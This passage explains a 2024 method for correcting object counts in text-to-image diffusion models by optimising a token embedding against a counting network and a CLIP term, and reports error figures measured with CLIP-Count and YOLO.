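CLIP can also support another score in the same way. To correct the number of objects in an image without retraining the generator, Zafar, Wolf and Schwartz (2024), in *Iterative Object Count Optimization for Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, add one artificial word to the prompt and adjust its embedding. A counting network estimates how many objects the image contains, the program changes the embedding to reduce the error, and the generator makes a new image. This takes about 30 rounds, or two minutes.

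With the count as the only target, the number could improve while the picture stopped showing the right thing. The team therefore added a second term based on CLIP:

$$L=|\text{count}-N|+\lambda\,L_{\text{CLIP}}$$

*N* is the requested number. The CLIP term is meant to keep the image matched to a text that leaves out the number, such as "A photo of cups", so CLIP only has to recognise the objects, which it does well. The counting network handles the quantity.

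The team tried two versions. One relied on the counting network CLIP-Count alone, and the other rescaled its estimates to match the object detector YOLO. They measured the average error in the number of objects with both tools, for requests of up to 25:

| Method | Error measured by CLIP-Count | Error measured by YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 15.6 | 14.9 |
| Optimised with CLIP-Count alone | 4.1 | 11.4 |
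| Optimised with CLIP-Count scaled to match YOLO | 9.3 | 7.7 |

Each version scored best on the tool that had guided it, so some of the gain probably reflects that tool's errors. Still, both versions improved on both measures. The average CLIPScore (multiplied by 100) also rose slightly, from 73.2 to as much as 74.4, but because CLIP was part of the target, this rise doesn't confirm that the images still matched their prompts.

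Zafar and colleagues found the CLIP term useful mainly for older generators, which easily lost the subject of the image. They note that it may be unnecessary for recent ones, which tend to keep the subject even when the program alters the prompt's embedding.
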